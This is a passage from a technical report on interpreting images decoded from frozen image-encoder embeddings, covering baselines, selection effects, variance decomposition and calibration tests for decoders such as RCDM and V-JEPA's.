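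The sampler settings also have to match. In the earlier guidance example, raising the weight from 1 to 3 raises the red collar's score from 0.49 to 0.89 bits, although the embedding is unchanged. These measurements should use a weight of 1.

### Choosing a baseline

There are several ways to run a decoder "without the embedding", and they hold different things fixed.

| Baseline | What stays as in the real run | Main weakness |
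|---|---|---|
| Null conditioning | Decoder and sampler | The decoder must have trained with a placeholder |
| Separate unconditional model | Training images, at best | A different network may have learned a different prior |
| Embeddings of other images | Decoder, sampler and the usual range of embeddings | Inferred details pass as well as encoded ones |
| Embeddings of other images in the same category | All of these, plus the category | The result depends on how narrow the categories are |
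| Noise vectors | Decoder and sampler | The decoder never trained on such inputs |
| Untrained encoder | Architecture and training images | The embedding still carries information about the original |

Null conditioning and embeddings of other images should give nearly the same answer. Averaged over the embeddings $h'$ of many images from the training population, a well-trained decoder draws a detail at the rate

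$$\mathbb E_{h'}\,[\,p(a\mid h')\,] = p(a),$$

which is also its rate under the placeholder. If the two rates differ much, the decoder has probably learned one of its two modes badly. Embeddings of other images are the more practical choice, because they work with any decoder, including RCDM, which has no placeholder. The noisy-embedding samples that Bordes and colleagues used as unconditional images come close to this baseline.

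Neither baseline separates encoded details from inferred ones. If an embedding stores only a dog's breed, and that breed usually wears red collars, the decoder will still draw red collars far more often with the embedding than without it. The right comparison here is with embeddings of other dogs of the same breed, which keep the breed and change everything else. In the fruit example, a yellow banana decoded from an embedding that stores only the category scores 0.85 bits against the embeddings of all fruit and 0 bits against those of other bananas. This kind of baseline removes only the associations that its categories capture, so comparing against other bananas would not remove a link between green bananas and orchards.

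Bordes and colleagues also decoded the average embedding of ImageNet's golden retriever photographs. An average may be unlike the embedding of any real photograph, so it seems safer to decode the embeddings of many individual photographs and count how often each detail appears.

Noise vectors contain no information about any image, but they make a poor baseline because a decoder trained on real embeddings has never received anything like them. A ResNet-50, the network behind most of the RCDM experiments, sets negative values to zero before its final averaging, so its embeddings have no negative numbers. About half of the numbers in a standard Gaussian vector are negative. Given such an input, the decoder may draw pictures that are distorted for reasons unrelated to its prior. If only half of these pictures show a nose, a nose in a real sample appears to get a full bit from the embedding instead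 of 0.03, which makes the embedding look more informative than it is.

An untrained encoder has the opposite fault. Its weights are random, but its output still depends on the photograph, and random filters respond differently to a bright, busy picture and a dark, smooth one. Bordes and colleagues decoded a satellite photograph of the Earth from the embeddings of an untrained ResNet-50 and of trained ones. Comparing them helps show what training added to the encoder, but using the untrained encoder as the no-embedding baseline hides content in the trained encoder's embedding. If 60 per cent of samples from the untrained encoder's embedding show the red collar, the collar's score falls from 4.6 bits to 0.7, even though the trained encoder may register it perfectly.

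### Swapping in the embedding of another image

The same comparison works for any score of how well a decoded image matches its original. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, review attempts to reconstruct, from brain recordings, pictures that people imagine. They propose a control that they call neural dependence. The researcher runs the finished system on the recording from a different trial, scores the output against the original target, and subtracts the result from the normal score. With embeddings in place of brain recordings, this is

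$$\Lambda = \mathbb E\,[s(\hat x(h), x)] - \mathbb E\,[s(\hat x(h'), x)],$$

where $s$ is the score, $\hat x(h)$ the image decoded from the right embedding and $\hat x(h')$ the image decoded from another one. Both runs use the same random seeds, so that the difference comes from the embedding and not from a lucky draw of noise. Dividing $\Lambda$ by the amount by which the normal score exceeds chance gives the fraction of the success that depends on having the right input.

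Zhang and colleagues recommend computing $\Lambda$ twice, with $h'$ taken from any other image and then from an image of the same category. Applied to three of the fruit encoders from the previous section, with the share of decoded fruits that match the original's colour as the score, the control gives these results:

| What the embedding stores | Right embedding | Embedding of any other fruit | Embedding of another fruit of the same category |
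|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Colour only, wrong in a random 10% of images | 82% | 50% | 70% |
| Category and colour | 100% | 50% | 82% |

The encoder that stores only the category and the one that stores colour unreliably have the same accuracy, and both lose 32 points when the substitute embedding can come from any other fruit. They differ only when the substitute comes from the same category, which doesn't lower the category-only encoder's score but lowers the other's by about 12 points.

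Zhang and colleagues present neural dependence as a proposal not yet validated on independent data. They also warn that a within-category drop doesn't show that the visible details were encoded. A general similarity score might fall because the swap changed the dog's pose, even though the decoder invented the collar in both runs. A claim about the collar needs a score that measures the collar specifically.

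Tests with human judges, who tend to reward natural-looking pictures, can include the same control. The judge sees the original and two images decoded by the same system, one from the right input and one from another input, and picks the better match. The same prior shapes both images, so realism no longer helps. Zhang and colleagues compiled published results from such tests on pictures that people had actually seen. The best method scored 84.3 per cent, while a method by Takagi and Nishimoto that renders its images with a latent diffusion model scored 49.6 per cent, no better than guessing.

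### The likelihood ratio and the best of many samples

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, make the same argument for any convincing result. Let $T$ mean that a reconstruction really carries information about its target, and $C$ that it looks convincing. By Bayes's theorem, seeing a convincing reconstruction multiplies the odds of $T$ by the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(C\mid T)}{\Pr(C\mid \neg T)}.$$

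Genuine reconstructions usually look convincing, so the numerator is often close to 1. The strength of the evidence then depends almost entirely on the denominator, the probability that a reconstruction looks convincing when it carries no information about the target. Training a generator for realism raises this probability.

Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate the effect with assumed numbers. If 95 per cent of genuine reconstructions and 90 per cent of spurious ones look realistic, the ratio is 1.06, or 0.08 bits, so realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. Suppose instead that the test is whether a reconstruction identifies the true image among 100 candidates, and that 90 per cent of genuine reconstructions and 1 per cent of spurious ones pass. The ratio is then 90, or 6.5 bits. The pass rate for spurious reconstructions is 1 per cent only if the candidates are hard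 to tell apart, so they should come from the same category.

They also explain why a sharp decoded picture can feel like overwhelming evidence. A viewer treats a match as a 1-in-$N$ coincidence, where $N$ is the enormous number of pictures the pixels could form. But the decoder draws from only a small fraction of those pictures. If it produces a convincing result with probability $\gamma$ when the target is absent, it has in effect only $1/\gamma$ options, which is 25 for the red collar and 1.02 for the nose. The viewer therefore overestimates the evidence by $\log_2(N\gamma)$ bits, an excess that Kamitani and Shirakawa call phantom evidence. Increasing the resolution raises both $N$ and the overestimate but adds no information about the original.

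Picking the best of several samples makes things worse. If $m$ independent samples each have probability $\gamma$ of showing the right detail by chance, the probability that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-\gamma)^m.$$

An unconditional decoder draws a red collar 4 per cent of the time, but if someone generates 20 samples, the chance that at least one has a red collar is 56 per cent. Seventeen samples are enough to bring that chance to one half. If they then show only the sample closest to the original, a red collar in it is worth at most 0.8 bits, down from 4.6. Zhang and colleagues cite a practical example, earlier work by Shirakawa and others that obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating repeatedly and selecting afterwards.

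The baseline should go through the whole procedure, including the selection. If a figure shows the best of 20 samples from the embedding, the baseline should be the best of 20 samples from another image's embedding, chosen by the same rule. Kamitani and Shirakawa contrast this with a shallow control that measures only how often the generator succeeds in a single attempt.

Choosing which detail to test after looking at the picture is also a form of selection. If 100 unrelated small details each have a 4 per cent chance of appearing under the prior, a picture drawn without the embedding will contain four of them on average. Each will look like a 4.6-bit coincidence to someone who notices it afterwards. It is safer to list the details from the original photograph before decoding, or to check whether a detail noticed in one sample appears again in new ones.

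Many successful reconstructions from one decoder are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share that decoder's shortcuts. Kamitani and Shirakawa show that with a correlation of 0.1 between results, even a thousand provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones.

Their framework is, as they say, ordinary Bayesian inference, and it doesn't specify what "target absent" means. For decoded images, the meaning depends on which baseline from the first table above is used, so anyone reporting a likelihood ratio should name the baseline.

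### Floor, ceiling and bottleneck in BrainBits

A score between 0 and 1 is hard to interpret without knowing what the decoder would score with no information and with perfect information. In *BrainBits*, Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024) present the most complete published design for measuring both, which they applied to systems that reconstruct images from brain scans. They worried that reconstructions were improving because the image generators had improved, and that researchers would mistake this for progress in reading the brain.

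Their main example, Brain-Diffuser, starts from about 14,000 measurements of activity in the visual areas of a person looking at a photograph. Linear regressions turn these into estimates of several embeddings of that photograph, and a pretrained diffusion model turns the estimates into a picture. Mayo and colleagues added three measurements:

- For the floor, they replaced the brain data with random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and repeated the training and the reconstruction.
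- For the ceiling, they gave the generator the true embeddings of the photograph in place of the estimates from the brain.
- For the curve in between, they forced the brain data through a linear bottleneck of $L$ numbers, trained the system again for each $L$, and scored the pictures.

Brain-Diffuser was evaluated on four measures of image similarity. Two of these are DreamSim, a learned measure of how similar two images look to people, and CLIP similarity, which compares the images' embeddings in a model trained on pictures and captions.

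| Measure | Floor | Ceiling | Floor as a share of the ceiling | Share of full performance with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 20% | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 55% | 95% |
| Structural similarity | 0.15 | 0.30 | 50% | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 7% | 89% |

With no brain data, the system still gets more than half of the highest CLIP similarity it could reach. A CLIP similarity of 0.6 is only 30 per cent of the way from that baseline to the maximum, so the raw score makes the decoder look better than it is. Raw structural similarity has the opposite problem, since 0.28 is close to the best this generator can do with perfect input, even though the scale ends at 1.

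Fifty numbers out of 14,000 gave most of the system's full performance on every measure. Full performance is what the system achieves with all of the brain data, which is different from the ceiling. The percentages are probably measured from the floor. They must be for a text-decoding system in the same paper, because Mayo and colleagues credit one bottleneck with 50 per cent of that system's performance on a measure whose floor is already 0.79.

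The bottleneck didn't use all 50 dimensions. About 16 principal components accounted for 95 per cent of its variance, against 2,257 for the brain data. Brightness, contrast and edge strength could be predicted from very small bottlenecks, and these predictions soon stopped improving as the bottleneck grew, while the class of the largest object became easier to predict. Mayo and colleagues conclude that the systems use little of the recordings and that the generator's prior supplies many of the details.

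That conclusion is plausible, but the number of dimensions is a loose measure of information. Fifty 32-bit numbers can in principle hold 1,600 bits. In brain scans each number is noisy and holds much less, but the embedding of a photograph has no such measurement noise, so a bottleneck of 50 numbers could pass on a great deal. A curve that levels off is also ambiguous, because the remaining dimensions may contain nothing useful or the system may be unable to use what they contain.

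The noise floor differs from feeding noise to a finished decoder because Mayo and colleagues trained the mapping on the noise, so it could learn to ignore its input. Since the training minimises squared error, the mapping does best by predicting something close to the average embedding for every input. The floor is therefore probably the score for a picture generated from an average embedding, not for a random draw from the prior. Such a picture may well score higher on pixel correlation than a random draw would.

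All three measurements can also be made on frozen image encoders. For RCDM, one would compress the embedding's 2,048 numbers to $L$ with a linear layer, train a decoder for each $L$ and plot the scores. Null conditioning or the embeddings of other images would give the floor. The ceiling is harder to choose, because the decoder already receives the true embedding. A natural choice is the same decoder design trained on a much richer description of the photograph, such as the full grid of patch vectors. Each point on the curve requires training a new decoder. Mayo and colleagues needed about a week on two graphics cards, even with the image generators already trained.

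The floor and ceiling also depend on the measure. An overall similarity score can't show whether the collar came from the embedding, but one can use the same design with a score for the collar alone.

### When the decoder fails

We can also credit the embedding with too little, by concluding that it lacks a detail because the decoder didn't draw it. A ceiling guards against this mistake.

The street-scene masks mentioned earlier come from the Cityscapes dataset. When Bordes and colleagues retrained only the decoder, the lost content came back. They therefore attribute the original failure to the decoder, and advise training or fine-tuning it on the kind of image one wants to study.

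However, the new decoder also had a new prior. Street masks resemble each other, with the road at the bottom, the sky at the top and buildings on either side, so a decoder trained on them would draw a plausible street from any embedding. Bordes and colleagues compared the pictures by eye and didn't measure how closely the decoder's output would match a mask if it were given a different mask's embedding. The prior alone would be very unlikely to produce an almost exact match, down to the positions of individual cars, so their conclusion is probably right. Swapping the embeddings of two masks that the decoder hadn't trained on would show whether it is.

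In a small preprint, *Do You Remember?*, Yu, Zheng and Yu (2026) used a similar comparison to argue that the information really was missing. They split a picture of a face into 1,024 discrete tokens, pass them through a language model that writes a skin analysis, and train a diffusion decoder to rebuild the picture from the model's internal activations. The first results showed a blurred facial outline and roughly the right skin tone, which they took as a sign that the language model keeps the structure of a face and loses the fine detail.

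Yu and colleagues later withdrew that reading. They trained the same decoder design twice, with the same data and settings, once on the token embeddings before the language model and once on the activations after it. Decoding the token embeddings gave clear faces, while decoding the activations gave pure noise. They now attribute the earlier outline to the decoder's prior and conclude that the activations contain almost no recoverable visual information.

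The first half of this argument is convincing, because a decoder trained only on faces will draw a face whether or not its input describes one. A generic outline is therefore no evidence about the activations. The second half doesn't follow, because a well-trained decoder could ignore uninformative activations and draw random faces, as any decoder does under null conditioning. A decoder that produces noise hasn't learned even the prior, which suggests that its training failed. For example, the activations may have had a numerical range that didn't suit settings chosen for the token embeddings. Yu and colleagues also mention a falling auxiliary loss as a sign that some visual signal survives.

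Their positive control shows that the decoder works when the information is in an easy form. It doesn't show that the decoder would find the same information in a language model's activations, which may be much harder to read. A stronger case that the information is missing would need a third decoder, trained on inputs that carry nothing about the picture. If that decoder and the one trained on the activations drew equally random faces, we could say that this design gets nothing from the activations, though a different decoder might still succeed.

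### Image content from outside the embedding

A baseline can also reveal that a decoder has a second source of information about the original. This probably happened in the second half of the preprint by Yu and colleagues. They built a "shared memory", a single matrix $M$ of 64 rows, from 99,007 photographs of faces, using a procedure that moves the most similar rows slightly towards each new picture. They then trained a decoder to reconstruct faces from $M$ and tested it on ten photographs it hadn't trained on.

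With 64 rows in the matrix $M$, structural similarity (higher is better) was 0.775, compared with 0.877 for a decoder that received each photograph's own 1,024 tokens. With 1,024 rows, it rose to 0.879. On LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference where lower is better, the 1,024-row matrix scored 0.056 and the tokens 0.071. Yu and colleagues take these results as confirmation that $M$ can serve as a memory for what the system has seen.

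But $M$ is the same for every photograph. If the decoder received only $M$ and random noise, its output would have the same distribution for all ten test photographs, and it couldn't match one of them better than another. This report therefore counts $M$ as part of the generative prior, and Yu and colleagues describe it as a general prior for human faces. Because portraits resemble each other, some of the similarity could come from that prior, and a floor would show how much. The prior is very unlikely, though, to explain scores level with those of a decoder that receives a description of each face, so something specific to each photograph must have reached the decoder by another route.

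Information about the photograph could have reached the decoder by at least two routes. The first is the procedure that updates $M$, which compares each part of a photograph with every row of $M$. If the decoder received the rows weighted by those comparisons, the weights would describe the photograph, and $M$ would act as a dictionary. The second is the noisy image that a diffusion decoder cleans up. If the tests began from a partly noised original, as training steps do, the input would already have contained information from the original. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier version of the system learned from the noisy input and bypassed the memory.

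The larger matrix scores better than the tokens, and the noisy image is a more likely reason than the comparison weights. The weights come from the tokens, so by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about a photograph than the tokens do, although a better prior could still raise the score by smoothing away blocky artefacts. The noisy image comes from a version of the photograph that was not converted to tokens, so it could supply information the tokens lost.

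Two runs would narrow this down. The first starts the decoder from pure noise, which removes any contribution from a blended original. The second keeps $M$ but takes the comparison weights from a different photograph. If the decoded face changes to match that photograph, the weights were carrying the photograph's content.

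## Variation across samples from one embedding and across embeddings

Bordes and colleagues interpret RCDM's samples by the rule that details shared across samples are encoded in the embedding and details that vary are not. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* uses the same rule to identify both what is encoded and what is not, and *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) applies it to V-JEPA, a video model. The rule needs no labels, so it can reveal details that nobody thought to test. But a shared detail can come from the decoder's prior, and an embedding can be informative about a detail that varies.

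### The premises of the rule

Suppose 20 samples from the embedding of one dog photograph all show a red collar. To conclude that the encoder registered the colour, we have to assume that:

- the decoder would have drawn other colours if the embedding allowed them;
- 20 samples are enough to reveal those other colours;
- the decoder doesn't draw red collars on nearly every dog anyway;
- the colour doesn't follow from something else in the embedding, such as the breed;
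- the decoder received nothing about the photograph except the embedding.

V-JEPA's decoder meets the last condition by design. The model predicts embeddings for hidden regions of a video, and the decoder receives only those predictions. The decoded regions still fit the visible video around them, so the predictions must have contained the information needed for that fit.

Suppose that 14 of the 20 samples show a red collar and six a blue one. To conclude that the encoder discarded the colour, we must assume that the decoder uses everything the embedding contains about collars. We must also assume that an embedding either fully determines a detail or contains no information about it, which is often false. In the fruit example, one encoder stores only colour, and stores the wrong one for a random 10 per cent of images. About one in ten samples from a "yellow" embedding will then not be yellow,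 so the colour varies between samples even though the encoder stores it.

If all samples from one embedding share a detail, either the embedding or the prior determines it, but if the detail varies, the embedding doesn't determine it in a form that this decoder can use.

### Variance within and between embeddings

To distinguish the embedding's effect from the prior's, we can compare the samples from one embedding with samples from others. Let $a$ be a detail that we can express as a number, such as the angle of a dog's head in degrees. The law of total variance splits its variance exactly:

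$$\operatorname{Var}(a) = \mathbb E[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid h)] + \operatorname{Var}(\mathbb E[a\mid h]).$$

The conditional variance $\operatorname{Var}(a\mid h)$ is the variance among samples from one embedding. The other term on the right is the variance across embeddings of each embedding's average angle.

Suppose the total variance is 100 and the mean conditional variance is 36. Differences between embeddings then account for the other 64 per cent of the variance. Knowing the embedding reduces the standard deviation from 10 degrees to 6. If the angles are normally distributed, this reduction corresponds to $\tfrac12\log_2(100/36) = 0.74$ bits of information about the angle.

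The conditional variance can differ greatly between photographs. An average of 36 could come from equal numbers of close-ups with a variance of 2 and photographs of distant dogs with a variance of 70. To make a claim about one photograph, we need the conditional variance for that photograph's embedding.

The split can also miss information that doesn't change the average. An encoder trained to ignore mirroring might store how far the head is turned but not in which direction. If left and right are equally likely, the average angle is zero for every embedding, and none of the variance appears tied to the embedding. Repeating the calculation with the absolute angle would reveal the stored information.

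Small numbers of samples make the embedding look more important than it is, because the averages differ by chance. With $n$ samples per embedding, the variance of the sample averages is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb E[a\mid h]) + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb E[\operatorname{Var}(a\mid h)].$$

In the example, this gives 68 with nine samples and 76 with three, although the true value is 64. Even if the embedding had no effect on the angle, three samples per embedding would give 33. Subtracting an estimate of the second term corrects the bias.

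For a yes-or-no detail with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. If half of the embeddings produce a red collar in 70 per cent of samples and the other half in 30 per cent, the variance across samples from one embedding is 0.21 and the total variance across all samples is 0.25. Only 16 per cent of the total variance comes from differences between embeddings, even though the embedding changes the probability of a red collar from 30 to 70 per cent.

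The two kinds of variation combine into four cases:

| Samples from one embedding | Samples from different embeddings | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The prior fixes the detail, as with a dog's nose |
| Agree | Differ | The embedding determines the detail, by encoding or inference |
| Vary | Differ in average or frequency | The embedding affects the detail but doesn't fix it |
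| Vary | Have the same distribution | The decoder draws the detail from its prior, because the embedding lacks it or the decoder can't read it |

We can't tell whether the encoder registers a detail in the first row without a photograph that lacks that detail, as with noses in the baseline test.

### Changing one attribute of the input

If samples from the same embedding agree on a detail but samples from different embeddings differ on it, the embedding may encode the detail or the decoder may infer it from context. To distinguish these cases, we can edit the original photograph so that only the detail changes, then encode and decode both versions. An inferred detail stays the same, because the context hasn't changed.

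For example, suppose we recolour many yellow bananas green and decode the embeddings from before and after the edit. The fruit encoders would give these results:

| What the embedding stores | Yellow samples before | Yellow samples after |
|---|---|---|
| Category only | 90% | 90% |
| Colour only, wrong in a random 10% of images | 82% | 18% |
| Category and colour | 100% | 0% |
| Background only | 50% | 50% |

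Using the same random noise for both embeddings makes small effects easier to see, because any difference between the two pictures then comes from the embeddings.

Bordes and colleagues shifted a photograph vertically, changed its scale, turned it grey and altered its colours, then drew three samples from the embedding of each version. They did this for ResNet-50 encoders trained with DINO, with SimCLR and with class labels.

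Samples from all three encoders reproduced changes in scale, in background colours and between grey and colour, even though DINO and SimCLR train encoders to ignore crops and colours. The samples didn't reproduce the vertical shift, probably because ResNet-50 averages over all positions before producing its embedding.

The dog and its surroundings were the same in each version, so the decoder couldn't have inferred the scale or the greyness from them. This is better evidence of encoding than agreement among samples from one unedited photograph, but it is still informal, because Bordes and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and drew few samples. Three samples would agree a quarter of the time on a two-valued detail that varied at random. Bordes and colleagues saw similar behaviour in other photographs.

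An edit may change more than the intended attribute. In another experiment, Bordes and colleagues slightly altered each pixel of a dog photograph to push a classifier towards the label "lion". The photograph still looked like a dog, but samples from the encoder trained with labels showed lions. Samples from the self-supervised encoders showed dogs until the alteration became visible. Recolouring a collar with editing software could likewise leave traces that affect the embedding. A useful control is to repaint the collar in its original colour with the same software and check that the samples stay the same.

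The decoder can also fail to reproduce a change that the embedding captures. If its training images included no green bananas, it may draw a yellow one from an embedding that clearly specifies green. Adding edited images to the decoder's training set would help rule this out.

### Comparing encoders and their outputs

The amount of variation can also help compare encoders and their outputs, such as the backbone and projector embeddings described earlier. When Bordes and colleagues drew nine samples per embedding, some projector samples showed a different kind of object from the photograph. They also applied the same edits to photographs and decoded the resulting projector embeddings. DINO's projector samples still followed changes in scale, but no longer followed changes in background colour or between grey and colour.

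They conclude that the projector, not the backbone, achieves most of the invariance that training aims for, and the difference in linear-probe accuracy supports this. But DINO's projector also returns only 256 numbers, while its backbone returns 2,048. The projector of Barlow Twins returns 8,192, and its samples looked much like those from its backbone, except that they followed colour changes less. Some of the loss in DINO's projector may therefore be due to its narrow output.

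*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* compares I-JEPA with MSN, an encoder trained to give similar embeddings for altered and partly hidden copies of an image. Samples from an I-JEPA embedding showed the same objects in the same poses but varied in fine detail and background. Samples from an MSN embedding also varied in pose, scale and the number of objects. The paper concludes that MSN discards much of the local structure that I-JEPA keeps. This fits the way the two encoders were trained. However, each encoder needed its own decoder, and the same pattern would appear if MSN's decoder had learned to use its embeddings less well.

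Two of the RCDM experiments suggest that the variation usually reflects the embedding. In one, Bordes and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings and picked out the photographs it classified with the highest and lowest confidence. The samples for the highest-confidence photographs all belonged to the photograph's class, while those for the lowest-confidence photographs showed a mixture of classes. The classifier and the decoder were trained separately, so low confidence and mixed samples are unlikely to have coincided by chance.

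In the other, they trained an encoder on pairs of crops without altering the colours, so that it could match the crops by colour alone. A linear classifier on its embeddings scored 95 per cent on training images but about 20 per cent on new ones. Samples from the embedding of a guitar photograph shared its colours but none of its shape, as the training method would lead us to expect.

### Masking part of the embedding

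We can also edit the embedding instead of the photograph. Bordes and colleagues took a photograph of a dog wearing clothes, found the photographs with the most similar SimCLR embeddings, and noted which of the 2,048 numbers were most often non-zero in that group. They set these numbers to zero in the original photograph's embedding and decoded the result. The samples showed various clothes, but no dog and none of the original background. Only one dog in the group wore clothes, so the numbers the group shared described the dog and the scene. When the researchers replaced these numbers with the values from a photograph of an unclothed dog, the samples showed that dog wearing various clothes.

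If a detail is stable before masking and varies afterwards, its stability depended on the masked numbers and not only on the prior. This doesn't show that those numbers encoded the detail itself, because they might have described the breed, from which the decoder inferred the detail.

The method for choosing the numbers also has unpredictable effects, because what disappears depends on what the similar photographs share. On another photograph, masking the most common numbers removed the background and kept the dog, while masking the least common ones kept the background and slightly changed the breed. A half-zeroed embedding may also be unlike anything in the decoder's training data, which could explain why some of the new backgrounds looked unnatural. Using values from another real photograph instead of zeros probably reduces this problem.

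### What distorts the variance

Classifier-free guidance makes samples from one embedding more alike and pushes samples from different embeddings apart. In the head-angle example, with normal distributions and ideal guidance at a weight of 3, the mean conditional variance falls from 36 to about 16, and the variance between embeddings rises from 64 to about 111. The share of variance tied to the embedding then appears to be 88 per cent instead of 64. The total variance also rises to 127, so comparing the samples with real photographs, whose variance is 100, would reveal a problem.

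Mode collapse, in which a generator produces only some of the possible images, also makes details look stable when the embedding does not determine them. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a known problem of generative adversarial networks and notes that diffusion models can also understate uncertainty. If the conditional variance of the head angle falls to 9 while the averages stay correct, the total variance falls to 73. Comparing this total with the photographs' variance again reveals the collapse.

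Conversely, a decoder that ignores $h$ produces the full variety of the prior from every embedding, so nothing appears to be encoded. Comparing its total variance with that of photographs doesn't reveal the failure, because the total is correct. A partial failure is harder to notice, since a decoder might follow the breed and pose but never learn to use the part of the embedding that describes collars.

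Agreement among a few samples also proves less than it seems to. If all $m$ samples agree, the share of exceptions that the decoder would draw could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/m}.$$

The limit is 63 per cent for three samples and 14 per cent for 20. Getting it below 5 per cent takes 59 samples that all agree.

The simplest measure of variation is the variance of each pixel, but small shifts in position can dominate it. Suppose every sample shows the same fence of black and white bars, each four pixels wide, and the samples differ only in a random sideways shift of up to one full cycle of bars. Each pixel is then black in half of the samples and white in the rest, which is the highest variance a pixel can have. A map of pixel variance would suggest that the embedding does not encode the fence. Conversely, a collar may cover so few pixels that changes in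 its colour between samples hardly affect the average variance.

It is better to align the samples first, or to measure the attribute directly, for example with a classifier for collar colour. The classifier's mistakes add variance, so it needs to be tested on decoded images.

### The calibration test

All these readings assume that the decoder's samples vary as much as the images that share the embedding do. We can test this because the original photograph is itself a draw from $p(x\mid h)$. We draw $x$ from the population and compute $h = f(x)$, so the originals with a given $h$ are distributed as $p(x\mid h)$ by definition. If the decoder samples from the same distribution, the original is statistically indistinguishable from the samples.

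To test whether the decoder's uncertainty is right on average, we can draw 19 samples for each of many photographs and measure the head angle in all 20 pictures. If the uncertainty is right, the original's angle is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. It should therefore fall below all the samples in 5 per cent of cases, above them all in 5 per cent and within their range in 90 per cent. The photographs must be new to the decoder, since it may have memorised those it trained on.

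If the true standard deviation of the head's angle is 6 degrees but is only 3 degrees in the decoder's samples, the decoder's 90 per cent intervals will contain the original angle only 59 per cent of the time. A reader of those samples would often wrongly take the angle to be settled.

*The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026) uses this rank test on reconstructed images of stars. It draws four samples per reconstruction, so the true pixel value should take each of the five ranks equally often. It aligns the samples before the comparison, because otherwise mirror-image reconstructions would count as disagreement.

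Most published tests of whether samples vary by the right amount come from fields such as image reconstruction, where a measurement takes the place of the embedding. Their results are mixed. Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, tested five image reconstruction methods, including a diffusion model. They repeatedly drew a true image, simulated a measurement of it, and checked how often the true image fell inside a region to which the method assigned a given probability. In a few cases the rates roughly matched the assigned probabilities, but in general the probabilities were unreliable. Some methods produced accurate images but poor estimates of uncertainty, so a decoder's accuracy doesn't guarantee that its samples vary by the right amount.

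*Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) compares diffusion samplers that fill in missing readings from a particle detector. DDRM was competitive in accuracy but overconfident, while RePaint and DDNM were better calibrated. The sampling method can therefore change how stable a detail looks across samples.

Samples from diffusion models can also vary too much. In *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026), 90 per cent intervals from 1,024 draws contained the true value between 88.6 and 93.5 per cent of the time on four electricity networks. At intermediate levels, however, the intervals on the largest network contained the truth up to 14 percentage points too often. The test left out signals that hardly vary, because any method covers them and including them would inflate the score.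 A test on decoded images should likewise leave out details that hardly vary, such as the presence of a nose on a face.

Bordes and colleagues didn't measure coverage for RCDM, so we don't know whether its samples vary too little or too much.

### Bad decoders that pass the calibration test

A decoder can be well calibrated even if it ignores the embedding. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Cataloging Astronomical Images* (2025) points out that a model which always returns the prior has perfect coverage. For example, if head angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees across all photographs, a decoder that draws angles from that full distribution will give wide intervals that contain the original at exactly the stated rates. Calibration therefore has to be considered alongside the variance between embeddings, which would be zero for this decoder.

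The same applies to a decoder that uses only part of the embedding. For example, a decoder might use the numbers that describe the breed, ignore those that describe the collar, and draw collar colours in the right proportions for each breed. It would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its collars would vary even if the embedding specified their colour. Passing the test therefore makes it safer to conclude that a stable detail is fixed, but adds little support for the claim that a varying detail is lost.

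Coverage errors can also cancel in an average over measurements. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally common measurements, where a region that should contain the original half the time contains it 70 per cent of the time for one and 30 per cent for the other, so the average is right. For decoded images, the samples might vary too much for close-ups and too little for distant dogs. Checking coverage separately for groups of similar photographs can reveal this, but coverage usually can't be checked for a single embedding because there is only one original.

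Remy and colleagues build on TARP, a test that handles whole images instead of single attributes. For each photograph, the tester picks a reference image and calculates what share of the samples is closer to the reference than the original is. If the decoder is right, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across photographs. But if the references are chosen without using the measurement, a decoder that only samples from the prior also passes. Remy and colleagues therefore place the references near an estimate made from the measurement, and move them for one part of the measurements at a time so that errors in different parts don't cancel. They prove that, averaged over enough such choices, the discrepancy from a uniform distribution is zero only if the decoder is exactly right.

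The proof requires every image to have a positive probability density given the measurement. A frozen encoder adds no noise, so only images with exactly the right embedding are possible, and the condition fails. Remy and colleagues solved this problem for noiseless MRI data by measuring distances only in the scanner's null space. A nonlinear encoder has no fixed null space, so their solution can't be applied directly. The test can still detect a bad decoder, but passing it doesn't prove that a decoder is good.

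### Regression decoders and the conditional mean

A regression decoder gives no samples to compare, but if it trained on squared error, its blur can still show uncertainty. As with the purple collar, it returns an average, because for a pixel value $a$ and an output $c$,

$$\mathbb E[(a-c)^2\mid h] = \operatorname{Var}(a\mid h) + (\mathbb E[a\mid h]-c)^2.$$

The decoder can reduce only the last term, which is zero when the decoder outputs the conditional mean. If the embedding determines the position of an edge only to within a range of eight pixels, the mean shows a ramp eight pixels wide. If a cup could be in either of two places, the mean shows two half-transparent cups.

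*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) uses a decoder of this kind to inspect a robot's world model. The decoder is a vision transformer trained on robot videos to turn the frozen encoder's output back into 256 × 256 pixel frames, one at a time, with a squared-error loss. The reconstructions show the robot and the objects it handles, but the background is blurry.

By the argument above, the blur suggests that the embedding doesn't determine the background's details. But Assran and colleagues attribute the blur partly to the decoder's limited capacity. A network that is too small can't compute the exact conditional mean and may return something smoother. Training a larger decoder on the same embeddings would help separate these causes, since any blur that disappeared must have come from the first decoder.

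Sharpness is also ambiguous. If all the training videos came from one laboratory with a shelf that never moved, the average frame would show a sharp shelf, and the decoder could draw it without using the embedding. This is unlikely for the shelf in the V-JEPA 2 reconstructions, because Assran and colleagues filmed it in their own laboratory and trained on videos from elsewhere, so its position probably came from the embedding.

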